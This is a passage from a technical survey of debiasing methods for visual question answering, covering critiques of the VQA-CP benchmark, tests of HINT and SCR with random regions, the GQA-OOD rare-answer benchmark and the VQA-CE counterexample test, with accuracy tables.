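At $\lambda = 4$, the regulariser gains 2.0 points on the test set and loses 2.3 on held-out questions. At $\lambda = 12$, nearly all of the gain is gone and the loss is 5.9 points. Teney, Kafle and colleagues interpret a similar result for the model trained on all questions as a sign of a real improvement in generalisation. The evidence is weak, because they chose the training epoch by test accuracy, a practice they criticise, and their tables give no error ranges. Still, every setting of $\lambda$ from 2 to 6 gains at least 1.5 points, so the result does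 not depend on a single value.

Unshuffling, a method from the same group, trains on several subsets of the data with different biases. It did better, gaining 4.7 points on "other" questions in the test set and losing only 0.8 on held-out ones. Researchers can therefore use the benchmark to detect improvements that random guessing can't explain, if they look at suitable questions, such as those in the "other" category.

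One reviewer of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* objected that the regulariser hurts in-domain accuracy. Teney, Kafle and colleagues replied that at $\lambda = 2$ it matched or beat the earlier methods that had in-domain results without retraining, on both in-domain and OOD data. Few papers had reported such results, so this is a weak standard. But the result at $\lambda = 2$ means that the large drop in in-domain accuracy at $\lambda = 12$ comes from choosing the weight that maximised overall test accuracy.

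### The recommendations and later practice

Teney, Kafle and colleagues would keep using VQA-CP, but with the same trained model tested on both in-domain and OOD data. The in-domain test would use 8,000 held-out training questions. They would base the analysis on questions of the "other" type, and accept training on these alone. They also advise researchers to tune baselines as carefully as their own method, show that the effect grows with the strength of a regulariser, and average small gains over several random seeds. They suggest that future benchmarks include several kinds and degrees of distribution shift instead of one.

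Holding out training data doesn't fully solve the problem of choosing settings, because held-out accuracy tends to be higher for models that keep the prior. In the table for all questions, choosing by held-out accuracy would give $\lambda = 0$. Grand and Belinkov had given this as their reason for using held-out data only to decide when to stop training, and for choosing their final models on the test set. They reported results for a wide range of settings to make the choice more transparent.

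The *VQA-CP Leaderboard*, maintained by RUBi co-author Corentin Dancette, records which papers used a validation set. Of its 26 entries for VQA-CP v2, 15 did not use one, including RUBi, LMH and CSS. Five did, and the other six are unmarked. Four of the five are by Teney and co-authors, and the fifth is by Grand and Belinkov. Dancette urges researchers to build a validation set from the training data, because otherwise they risk fitting the biases of the test set. Using one does not always remove that risk. RandImg is marked as having used a validation set, but its listed score of 55.37% comes from the setting that performed best on the test set.

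The list is little help in judging the effect of the critique, since most of its entries are from 2020 or earlier and it was last updated in March 2022. Later papers are more informative. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) repeated all three objections and wrote that researchers still used the test set to select models for nearly all methods. Their benchmark, VQA-VS, has a validation set of 32,723 questions and an in-domain test set of 164,264, both with the same answer distribution as the training data, so researchers can measure in-domain and OOD accuracy without retraining. Si and colleagues argue for selecting models on in-domain data even though it can't predict OOD accuracy, because someone deploying a model would not know the new distribution either. GQA-OOD, another later benchmark, does provide OOD validation data.

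Other researchers continued to use VQA-CP much as before. Kolling (2022), in *Efficient Counterfactual Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, used the answer frequencies in the training set to assign answers to altered examples, and presented the best VQA-CP v2 score to date as a main result. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (September 2025) still used both versions of VQA-CP as its main test and reported VQA v2 separately. It called the benchmark a rigorous test of debiasing because the answers are deliberately skewed, which is the feature that the random baseline exploits.

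## Whether the accuracy gains come from looking at the right part of the image

VQA-CP was intended to make a high score a sign of grounding, but the baselines of Teney, Kafle and colleagues reach high scores without it. A more direct test uses HINT and SCR, two methods from 2019 that train a model to rely on the regions people consider relevant. If their gains come from grounding, the gains should disappear when the model is trained to rely on the wrong regions.

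### HINT and SCR

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), which fine-tunes a trained UpDn model on the human attention maps of VQA-HAT. Cadene and colleagues also used these maps to examine RUBi. People made the maps by sharpening parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question about it. The maps cover about 6% of the VQA data.

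For each image region, HINT computes a human importance from the map and a network importance $\alpha_r$, which is essentially the sum of derivatives that CSS uses to score objects. The two are on different scales, so HINT compares only their rankings:

$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{VQA}$$

Here $S$ contains the pairs of regions that the network and the people rank in opposite order. If people consider a bat more important than the crowd, but the network gives the bat an importance of 0.2 and the crowd 0.5, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss.

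On VQA-CP v2, HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights gave only 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the layers after the attention step can still ignore the image, whereas the gradients HINT uses depend on the whole network.

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, also considered the wrong answers. In VQA-CP, models often mistake bathrooms for bedrooms, which are more common in training. A sink should count towards "bathroom", but it may raise the score of "bedroom" even more. Their method, SCR, starts with a set of six objects that probably matter. One loss term penalises the model if objects outside the set influence the correct answer more than the most influential object inside it. A second term reduces that object's influence on up to five wrong answers that the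 model ranks above the correct one.

The comparison table in the CSS paper lists HINT at 47.70% and SCR at 49.45%, the same scores Wu and Mooney give. Yes/no questions account for about 8.6 of the 9.8 points SCR gains over UpDn, and its accuracy on number questions falls slightly.

SCR reached 49.45% when trained on explanations written by people. It still reached 48.47% when objects were chosen only by matching nouns from the question and answer, although these sets contained little more than half of the objects in the sets based on human explanations. The exact choice of objects apparently made little difference to accuracy.

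### Training on irrelevant and random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, fine-tuned UpDn with HINT and SCR under four conditions:

- "Relevant" uses the human importance scores.
- "Irrelevant" replaces each score $s$ with $1-s$, so that the least relevant regions count most.
- "Fixed random" gives each region a random score between 0 and 1.
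- "Variable random" draws new random scores in every epoch.

The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs. The VQA v2 column is for models trained on that dataset.

| Method and regions | VQA-CP v2 training | VQA-CP v2 test | Test, yes/no | Test, other | VQA v2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, relevant | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
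| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| HINT, variable random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, relevant | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, variable random | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.5 |

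Overall test accuracy is practically the same whichever regions the training favours. Comparing the variants of each method gave p-values of 0.3 or more. A high p-value doesn't prove that two models are equal, but the largest difference in test accuracy is only 0.2 points. The model trained on relevant regions and its variants were also right or wrong on the same questions about 90% of the time.

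The choice of regions did make some difference within answer types. SCR scores 2.9 points higher on "other" questions with relevant regions than with random ones, but 4.4 points lower on yes/no questions. Even on "other" questions, SCR with relevant regions scores less than a point above plain UpDn, so the benefit of the human annotations is small.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that both methods act as regularisers that make the model forget the training prior. On VQA-CP v2, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so forgetting the prior is enough to raise yes/no accuracy. The drop of 8 to 14 points in training accuracy fits this account because, they argue, a grounded model should do well on both the training and test sets. However, the drop is weaker evidence than the results with random regions, since giving up the prior can lower training accuracy even in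 a grounded model.

The results on VQA v2 support the same conclusion. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small gain, from 62.85% to 63.38%, after fine-tuning on the whole training set. Shrestha and colleagues also saw small gains in that setting, but accuracy fell throughout fine-tuning when they used only the questions with human annotations, as they did for VQA-CP.

### A regulariser that uses no regions

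If forgetting the prior is enough, a method that knows nothing about regions should work as well. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues added a second loss that trains the model to give every answer a score of zero:

$$L = L_{BCE}(\hat s, s) + \lambda L_{BCE}(\hat s, 0)$$

Here $\hat s$ are the model's scores and $s$ the correct targets. The extra term penalises right and wrong answers alike. Fine-tuning with this loss on a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set, between the results for HINT and SCR. Accuracy was 69.8% on yes/no questions and 47.8% on "other" questions, almost the same as for SCR with relevant regions. Using all the training data gave 48.2% overall.

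The reason this works isn't obvious. As with CSS's all-zero labels on plain UpDn, a model that fully minimised the loss would shrink all its scores by the same factor and keep their order. The gain probably arises before training reaches that point, since the reported results come from the eighth epoch of fine-tuning. The derivative of the extra term with respect to an answer's logit is proportional to $\hat s$, so the term initially pushes down an answer with a score of 0.9 nine times as hard as one with a score of 0.1. Because all questions share the network's weights, this may weaken the most common answers in general.

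### Later attempts to make region training work

The negative result concerns these two methods, and later work suggests the idea behind them can have some effect. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accepted that the earlier gains persist when the regions are random, but they improved both in-domain and OOD accuracy by combining four objectives. One trains the model to be uncertain when the important regions are missing, and another trains it to ignore changes in unimportant ones.

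In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) used GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions with annotated objects, re-split in the same way as VQA-CP. They found that the object detector had captured everything relevant for only 30% of their training questions, so the visual grounding methods often trained the model to rely on regions that did not contain the necessary information.

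With the detector's output, HINT lowered UpDn's OOD accuracy from 43.18% to 41.77%, and SCR lowered it to 42.89%. When Reich and Schultz corrected the objects in the training data, UpDn alone scored 45.40%, with HINT 46.47% and with SCR 46.63%. Correcting the objects helped more than either method. The corrections did not consistently help on a version of VQA-HAT re-split in the same way, perhaps because its annotations are much sparser.

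### Distribution bias and shortcut bias

*Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, by Han and colleagues, extends the analysis to RUBi, LMH and CSS. It divides language bias into distribution bias and shortcut bias. Distribution bias is the uneven frequency of answers within a question type, which LMH's bias-only model captures. Shortcut bias is a link between particular words and an answer, such as "in the water" and "boat". RUBi's question-only branch can learn such links.

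They supported the distinction with the vision-only test described in the section on LMH, where LMH gained about 10 points but RUBi scored 23.53%, almost 10 points below UpDn. But both kinds of bias can be predicted from the question alone, so they are a coarser and a finer form of the same language prior.

Han and colleagues also used human attention to choose which objects CSS removes from images, then inverted the importance scores so that it removed irrelevant objects instead. Accuracy was 58.05% with inverted scores, compared with 57.91% for CSS with altered images only.

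For the second, they removed no objects or words. Each training step had an ordinary round and a round in which they deleted the model's highest-ranked answers from the list of correct ones. LMH scored 58.12% with this "inverse supervision" and 58.11% with CSS. The result agrees with that of Gat and colleagues, who also left the images and questions unaltered. On VQA v2, the same procedure lowered LMH's accuracy to 43.29% overall and to 33.22% on yes/no questions, where guessing would score far higher.

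### The Greedy Gradient Ensemble

The method that Han and colleagues propose, the Greedy Gradient Ensemble (GGE), fits the two biases first and trains the main model on what remains. If the bias models give the correct answer a combined score $H$, the main model's target for that answer is

$$2\,\sigma(-2H)$$

instead of 1. With answer frequencies alone as the bias, a yellow banana whose colour has a frequency of 0.8 gets a target of 0.34, while a green one with a frequency of 0.05 gets 0.95.

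With UpDn as the main model, GGE scored 48.27% on VQA-CP v2 when it modelled only distribution bias, 44.62% with only shortcut bias, and 57.32% with both. Accuracy on "other" questions rose from 45.82% to 49.59%, a larger gain than LMH or CSS made in the same comparison. These results come from the last training epoch, so the model was not chosen by its test accuracy. But overall accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 63.79% to 59.11%, and yes/no accuracy was higher on VQA-CP (87.04%) than on VQA v2 (73.27%). CSS shows a similar pattern, so GGE may also benefit from prior inversion.

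### Measuring whether correct answers rest on the right region

Han and colleagues also measured grounding. They count an answer as correctly grounded if the regions people marked as relevant are among those with the most attention, usually the top four. CGR is the share of right answers that are correctly grounded, and CGW is the same share among wrong answers. Their main measure, Correct Grounding Difference (CGD), is CGR minus CGW. They reason that a model that attends to the right region but still answers wrongly is probably relying on language. All values are percentages on VQA-CP v2.

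| Model | Accuracy | CGR | CGW | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.89 | 44.27 | 40.63 | 3.91 |
| HINT | 47.50 | 45.21 | 34.87 | 10.34 |
| HINT, inverted regions | 47.20 | 42.01 | 39.11 | 2.90 |
| RUBi | 45.42 | 39.60 | 33.33 | 6.27 |
| RUBi with inverse supervision | 48.16 | 47.55 | 33.73 | 13.83 |
| LMH | 52.73 | 46.44 | 35.84 | 10.60 |
| LMH with CSS | 58.11 | 46.70 | 37.89 | 8.81 |
| GGE | 57.32 | 42.74 | 27.47 | 15.27 |

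(For UpDn, subtraction gives 3.64, but the paper prints 3.91.)

RUBi, LMH and CSS all have a higher CGD than UpDn. But LMH's and CSS's right answers are hardly better grounded than UpDn's, and RUBi's are less well grounded. Adding CSS to LMH raises accuracy by more than five points but lowers CGD. GGE's high CGD comes entirely from its low CGW, since its right answers are slightly less well grounded than UpDn's.

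CGD can also rise when a model's attention does not change. Suppose a model attends to the right region for 60 of 100 yes/no questions and 30 of 100 "what" questions, but its attention has no influence on its answers. If it gets 40 of each kind right, CGR and CGW are both 45%, so CGD is 0. If prior inversion then raises the number of correct yes/no answers to 80, CGR rises to 50%, CGW falls to 37.5% and CGD rises to 12.5, although the model makes no better use of the image.

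These numbers are invented, but two published results suggest that the concern is justified. Inverse supervision uses no information about image regions, yet it more than doubled RUBi's CGD. S-MRL, the main model from the RUBi paper, had a CGD of 14.62 without debiasing, which is higher than LMH's CGD on UpDn.

### What attention and gradients reveal

Attention weights are weak evidence of which parts of an image a model used. Selvaraju and colleagues masked one region at a time and measured how much the score of the predicted answer changed. The rank correlation with this change was only 0.10 for attention weights and 0.48 for gradients, which is still far from 1. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a region's features, which can differ from the effect of removing the region.

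Gradients are also a problematic test for a method that trains on them. Shrestha and colleagues found that HINT raised the correlation between gradients and human attention from 0.011 to 0.102, so it shifted the model's sensitivity towards relevant regions. But training on random regions also raised the correlation, to between 0.051 and 0.057, and gave the same accuracy. Even after training on relevant regions, the most influential region was outside the three most relevant ones for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's.

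*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) used a stricter measure, which checks whether a model relied on the relevant objects to produce its answer. On VQA-CP v2, UpDn answered 14% of the questions correctly with good grounding and 36% correctly without it. For LXMERT, a pretrained transformer, the figures were 11% and 40%. Correct answers on this benchmark therefore often don't require good grounding.

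They also built a test that does require good grounding for most questions. They replaced an object in the image's features, for example a cat with a dog, and changed the correct answer to match. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.09% to 16.27%, and it answered only 3.7% of the altered questions correctly without good grounding. They did not test RUBi, LMH or CSS on it.

### What carries over to RUBi, LMH and CSS

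The comparison between relevant and random regions applies only to HINT and SCR, because RUBi and LMH receive no information about regions. The zero-score regulariser is still relevant to RUBi and LMH, because it shows that UpDn can gain almost nine points on VQA-CP v2 without any training aimed at improving its use of the image. RUBi's own paper reports a smaller gain on UpDn, of 4.5 points. LMH gains more, but the vision-only test suggests that much of its gain comes from penalising common answers. Neither method's score is good evidence of grounding, though these results don't rule out some improvement in it.

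The case against CSS is more direct. CSS uses the same sensitivity score as SCR to select objects, and its accuracy stayed the same when Han and colleagues had it remove irrelevant objects or no objects at all.

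## Accuracy on rare answers: the GQA-OOD test

Avoiding the most common training answers helps on VQA-CP because the split reverses many of the answer frequencies. In most other datasets, answers that are common in training, such as "red" for the colour of roses, are also common in the test set, so a model that relies on the language prior goes wrong mainly on rare answers. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, built the GQA-OOD benchmark to measure accuracy on these rare answers. They tested RUBi and two of the methods by Clark and colleagues, and all three made UpDn less accurate on them.

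### How the benchmark separates rare from frequent answers

The questions come from GQA, an automatically generated dataset. Its annotations assign each question to a local group, based on the type of question and the thing it is about. For example, questions about the colour of roses form one group. GQA's validation set has about 132,000 questions in 37,000 local groups. Kervadec and colleagues selected and divided these groups as follows.

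1. For each group, compute the entropy of its answers and divide it by the highest value possible for that number of answers. With $d$ different answers that have shares $p_1, \dots, p_d$, the normalised entropy is
$$\bar e = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i.$$
It is 1 if all answers are equally common and approaches 0 as one answer takes over.
2. Keep only groups with a normalised entropy below 0.9.
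3. Within each remaining group, compute the average number of questions per answer. Answers with at most $\alpha = 1.2$ times this number form the tail, and the others form the head.

Suppose that a group contains 20 questions about the colour of roses, with these invented counts:

| Answer | Questions | Share $p$ | $-p \log p$ | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 12 | 0.60 | 0.306 | head |
| white | 4 | 0.20 | 0.322 | tail |
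| pink | 3 | 0.15 | 0.285 | tail |
| yellow | 1 | 0.05 | 0.150 | tail |
| Total | 20 | 1.00 | 1.063 | |

The highest possible entropy for four answers is $\log 4 = 1.386$, so the normalised entropy is 0.77 and the group stays in the benchmark. With counts of 7, 5, 5 and 3, the normalised entropy would be 0.97 and the group would be excluded. The average is five questions per answer, which makes the cut-off between head and tail six. The 12 questions with the answer "red" belong to the head, and the other eight to the tail.

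A model that always answers "red" gets 100% on the head of this group, 0% on the tail and 60% overall. One that always answers "white" gets 50% on the tail and 0% on the head. Avoiding common answers can raise tail accuracy here too, but the resulting errors on common answers lower head accuracy.

A group with only two possible answers passes the entropy threshold only if one of them is correct for more than about 68% of the group's questions. Two-answer groups are easier to balance, and GQA-OOD has a larger share of open questions than GQA. This affects the comparison with VQA-CP, where most of the gains came from yes/no questions.

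The final test set is small, with 1,733 head questions and 1,063 tail questions. The validation set has 33,882 and 17,163.

### Differences from VQA-CP

GQA-OOD changes only the evaluation data. Models train on the usual GQA training set, and each gets a head score and a tail score, so researchers don't have to train a second copy to measure in-domain accuracy. The validation set is also split into head and tail, so researchers can choose settings by OOD accuracy without using the test set. These features avoid two of the problems that Teney, Kafle and colleagues found in work on VQA-CP.

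The third problem was that methods could exploit the known direction of the shift. On GQA-OOD, the direction depends on the context. For example, "blue" is a rare answer for roses but a common one for violets. VQA-CP would put questions about either flower under the same question type, "what color is the". A method that penalises the common answers to that question type gains much less on GQA-OOD, which divides questions into local groups.

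The rare answers are also rare in the world, or at least in photographs. The version of GQA that most researchers use has a smoothed answer distribution, but some tendencies remain, such as roses being red.

### Whether tail accuracy detects reliance on the prior

Low OOD accuracy does not always mean that a model relies on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), a study of question answering on text, found cases where OOD results were largely independent of a model's reliance on spurious features. A new OOD measure therefore needs its own test of whether it detects shortcuts.

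Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn once on the smoothed, balanced GQA training set and once on the original, unbalanced questions, which contain stronger priors. Because the unbalanced set is ten times as large, they divided it into ten parts and averaged the results. Overall validation accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% with balanced and 59.8% with unbalanced training, but tail accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.9%. When they lowered $\alpha$ so that only the rarest answers counted, tail accuracy fell from 24.6% to 18.3%. Tail accuracy is therefore much more sensitive than overall accuracy to this difference in bias.

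Rare answers could also be harder for reasons unrelated to priors, such as unusual objects being hard to recognise. A model given the annotated objects instead of the detector's output helps to separate these explanations. Its accuracy hardly changed with the rarity of the answer, whereas every model that worked from the photograph did much worse on the rarest answers. The tail questions are therefore no harder for a model with perfect information about the image. Ordinary models presumably rely on the prior where their recognition fails, so a low tail score can reflect both weak vision and a strong prior.

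A high score doesn't prove grounding either, since models can also pass OOD tests through shortcuts, as Reich and Schultz found.

### Lower accuracy with RUBi, Learned-Mixin and Bias Product

The table gives percentage accuracy for UpDn with each debiasing method. The figures after ± are standard deviations over at least four training runs. "RUBi, branch kept" is a variant that still uses the question-only branch at test time.

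| Method | GQA-OOD tail | GQA-OOD head | GQA, overall | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 ± 0.9 | 49.1 ± 1.1 | 51.6 | 40.1 |
| RUBi | 35.7 ± 2.3 | 40.8 ± 2.7 | 43.6 | 44.2 |
| Learned-Mixin | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 35.9 ± 1.2 | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| Bias Product | 30.8 ± 1.0 | 34.5 ± 0.5 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| RUBi, branch kept | 42.1 ± 1.0 | 49.4 ± 1.5 | 51.9 | 47.6 |

RUBi loses more than six points on the tail and Learned-Mixin almost ten, although both gain on VQA-CP. These losses are well outside the variation between runs. The losses on the head are larger, so the gap between head and tail narrows from 7.0 points for plain UpDn to 3.7 for Learned-Mixin and Bias Product. The gap alone is therefore a misleading measure of debiasing, because it narrowed while accuracy fell on both the head and the tail.

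The table's Learned-Mixin scores come from two versions of the method. The 52.0% on VQA-CP is the score of LMH, which includes the entropy penalty. On GQA, Kervadec and colleagues left the penalty out because it lowered accuracy, and more so at higher weights. Without the penalty, Clark and colleagues report 48.69% on VQA-CP, which would still be the highest score in the column. The penalty also lowered accuracy on VQA v2.

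Kervadec and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the rarity of the answers. With Learned-Mixin and Bias Product, and to a lesser extent with RUBi, the curves were flatter for frequent answers, while accuracy on the rarest answers stayed almost the same. They conclude that the methods stop a model from learning prominent regularities of the training data but don't teach it the finer distinctions it needs for rare cases.

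Some of the accuracy lost with Learned-Mixin and Bias Product could come from how Kervadec and colleagues built the bias-only models for GQA. They used answer frequencies in local groups instead of in the 65 question types. There are about 133,000 local groups for 1.7 million questions, or fewer than 13 questions per group on average. If all training questions in a small group happen to have the answer "red", the bias-only model predicts "red" with near certainty, and the main model learns almost nothing from those questions.

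### RUBi with its question branch at test time

When Kervadec and colleagues kept RUBi's question-only branch, tail accuracy returned to 42.1% and head accuracy to 49.4%, about the same as for plain UpDn. The head increase is expected, since the branch has learned which answers are common. They took the equal recovery on the tail as evidence that preventing a model from learning frequent patterns doesn't necessarily make it better at rare ones.

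The recovery also suggests that RUBi's main model had relied on the branch for some ordinary understanding of the question. Some of the published examples look like failures of such understanding. Asked "Is the shirt brown or blue?", UpDn with RUBi answered "light blue", which was not one of the options. Asked which kind of clothing was white, UpDn with Learned-Mixin or Bias Product answered "long sleeved", whereas plain UpDn gave the more sensible answer "coat". The correct answer was "glove". These are only two examples, chosen to illustrate the benchmark, and plain UpDn got both questions wrong too.

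The same variant scored 47.6% on VQA-CP v2, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. This is no lower than the published 44.2% for ordinary RUBi on UpDn, so RUBi achieves most or all of its gain on that benchmark even when the model keeps its direct route from question to answer.

### Later tests, including LMH and CSS

Kervadec and colleagues did not test CSS, and their final comparison left out LMH. Two later papers repeated the test of RUBi, and one also tested CSS and LMH. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) extends the Greedy Gradient Ensemble, and *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) introduces GenB. Each cell gives tail accuracy, then head accuracy.

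| Source | UpDn | RUBi | LMH | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kervadec and colleagues | 42.1 / 49.1 | 35.7 / 40.8 | – | – |
| *General Greedy De-bias Learning* | 42.73 / 49.41 | 41.67 / 47.87 | – | – |
| *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* | 42.13 / 49.16 | 43.37 / 47.37 | 40.73 / 45.93 | 41.20 / 46.11 |

The UpDn scores agree closely across the three tests, but RUBi's effect on tail accuracy ranges from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. With 1,063 tail questions, an accuracy of 42% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone. RUBi's small gain is therefore no more reliable than the small losses of LMH and CSS, and its large loss in the first test probably depends on implementation details. None of the three tests showed a clear benefit on rare answers, and RUBi lowered head accuracy in all of them.

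CSS, presumably again applied to LMH, raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by about 19 points over plain UpDn. On the GQA-OOD tail, it scores half a point above LMH and 0.9 points below UpDn. If CSS had taught the model to look at the relevant objects, one would expect at least some of the VQA-CP gain to carry over to rare answers.

RUBi's accuracy depends heavily on the input to its bias-only branch. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* also gave the branch group labels in place of the question, and tail accuracy fell to 17.51% with local groups and 6.60% with 115 broader ones. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, had run a similar experiment on seven methods from different fields, measuring the average of head and tail accuracy in a single run per method. Plain UpDn scored 44.8%, and all five methods that received explicit bias labels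 scored lower, with RUBi last at 24.1%. That result is weak evidence about ordinary RUBi, whose branch takes the question as input.

The two methods without bias labels did slightly better than plain UpDn in that comparison. The better one, spectral decoupling, scored 46.9%. It adds a penalty that keeps the model's logits close to a fixed value. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* retested it and reported tail accuracy of 44.49%, against 42.73% for UpDn. The best version of that paper's own method reached 44.67%, and GenB reached 45.63% and also raised head accuracy to 51.76%. Debiasing can therefore help on this benchmark, but by two to four points, whereas the same two methods gained almost 20 on VQA-CP v2.

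Using a stronger model helped more than debiasing. LXMERT, which is pretrained on about nine million image-sentence pairs, scored 49.8% on the tail and 57.7% on the head in the original tests without debiasing.

### How much prior was left to remove

The main reason for caution about these results is that Kervadec and colleagues trained the debiasing methods only on the balanced GQA training set. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* attributes the weak effect of debiasing on GQA-OOD to this set, because smoothing and machine-generated questions leave less bias than VQA-CP has. A method that removes a strong prior can't gain much where the prior is weak, and it can still do damage. The low scores therefore don't show that RUBi or LMH would fail on data with strong natural priors. Training them on the unbalanced GQA questions would have tested that better, because UpDn itself loses 3.5 points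 on the tail there.

However, UpDn still has a seven-point accuracy gap between head and tail answers after balanced training, so there was something left to correct. People who apply these methods to new data will often not know how strong the data's priors are, so a method that lowers accuracy whenever those priors are weak is risky.

A smaller limitation is that GQA's questions have a uniform, synthetic syntax and its answers cover only 70% of those in VQA v2. Kervadec and colleagues accept this because GQA gives them precise control over the groups, which the human-written questions of VQA v2 would not allow.

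Few researchers used GQA-OOD to study debiasing at first, and the survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* noted in 2023 that similar datasets had also seen limited use. The survey's GQA-OOD table lists four models, none with debiasing, and gives their accuracy on head and tail questions combined, a figure that frequent answers dominate. Newer OOD tests evaluate vision-language models. *OODBench* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-4o scores 86.72% on in-domain data and 58.92% on the benchmark's harder OOD set, so large gaps are not limited to small models like UpDn.

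## Shortcuts that combine question and image: the VQA-CE and VQA-VS tests

VQA-CP and GQA-OOD both group questions by what is asked, so they test for shortcuts that a model can learn without the image. Other shortcuts also depend on the image. In the VQA v2 training data, if a question contains the words "what" and "sport" and the photograph shows a racket, the answer is nearly always "tennis". A model that has learned this pattern uses the image, but it may answer "tennis" even when the question is about a sports field in the background. RUBi's question-only branch and LMH's bias-only model never receive the image, so neither can learn such patterns.

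*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) introduced the VQA-CounterExamples test (VQA-CE) to measure how much models rely on these shortcuts. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on RUBi, and the fourth, Damien Teney, had led the critique of VQA-CP.

### Mining rules from the training data

The method searches the training data for simple rules that predict the answer.

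1. List the words in each question, the objects that a detector finds in the image, and the answer. There are about 13,000 possible words, 1,600 object labels and 3,000 answers. The lists ignore word order and the positions of the objects.
2. Find all combinations of items that occur together in at least eight or so of the roughly 413,000 training examples.
3. Turn each combination that includes an answer into a rule. The words and objects are its condition, and the answer is its prediction. The rule's support is the number of training examples that meet the condition, and its confidence is the share of these for which the prediction is correct.
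4. Discard rules with a confidence below 30%. Where several rules have the same condition, keep the one with the highest confidence. Drop a longer rule if a shorter one with part of the same condition predicts the same answer more reliably.

The rule "what, sport, racket, so tennis" has a support of 667 and a confidence of 98.05%, so it fails on 13 training examples. It matches 291 validation examples and fails on three. One of these three is "What sport field is in the background?", where the answer is "soccer" although the image contains a racket.

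Dancette and colleagues found about 1.12 million rules. Some 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the rest, about 90%, mix the two. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* takes this to mean that 90% of the dataset's bias is multimodal, but the figure is a share of rules and doesn't measure how strongly models rely on them. Mixed rules are common because there are more ways to form them. A six-word question and an image with ten labelled objects give 560 combinations of three items, 420 of which contain both words and objects.

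Dancette and colleagues tested how well the rules predict answers by combining 115,718 of them into a classifier that takes a confidence-weighted vote. It answered 42.26% of the VQA v2 validation set correctly, slightly less than a question-only network (44.12%).

### Questions on which every matching rule fails

A validation question is a counterexample if at least one rule matches it and every matching rule gives a wrong answer. The validation set has 63,298 counterexamples (30%). Another 147,681 questions have at least one matching rule that gives the right answer, and these form the "easy" set. No rule matches the remaining 3,375. Models trained on the ordinary VQA v2 training set need no retraining for this test.

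Most yes/no questions end up in the easy set, presumably because one correct rule is enough to put a question there, and some of the rules that match these questions predict "yes" while others predict "no". The counterexamples are mainly questions that begin with words such as "what", "where" or "why". VQA-CE therefore gives little weight to the yes/no questions that account for most of the gains on VQA-CP.

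Low accuracy on the counterexamples doesn't prove that a model uses shortcuts. Open questions are harder than yes/no questions for any model, and some counterexamples come from detector errors, such as a scooter labelled as a skateboard. Dancette and colleagues checked examples by hand and found that only a minority had wrong or ambiguous annotations.

They also looked for rules that always agree with a model's answers, which is more direct evidence. One such rule predicts "surfing" if the question contains "doing" and the image shows a man, a surfboard and a hand. It matches 55 validation questions and is right on 48. UpDn and ViLBERT, a pretrained transformer for images and text, both answered "surfing" to all 55. A question-only model agreed with the rule on fewer than a quarter of them. This is one of the most extreme cases among more than a million rules, so it shows that models sometimes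 behave as if they followed a rule, but not how often.

### Small gains on the counterexamples

The table gives percentage accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set. All debiasing methods use UpDn as the main model. RandImg is the random-image baseline from the critique of VQA-CP, and the zero-score regulariser comes from Shrestha and colleagues. LfF ("learning from failure") gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased second model gets wrong.

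| Method | All questions | Counterexamples | Change from UpDn | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 44.12 | 11.59 | −22.32 | 58.61 |
| UpDn | 63.52 | 33.91 | – | 76.69 |
| RUBi | 61.88 | 32.25 | −1.66 | 75.03 |
| LMH | 61.15 | 34.26 | +0.35 | 73.12 |
| LMH with CSS | 53.55 | 34.36 | +0.45 | 62.08 |
| Zero-score regulariser | 62.96 | 33.26 | −0.65 | 76.18 |
| LfF | 63.57 | 34.27 | +0.36 | 76.60 |
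| RandImg | 63.34 | 34.41 | +0.50 | 76.21 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 39.24 | +5.33 | 80.50 |

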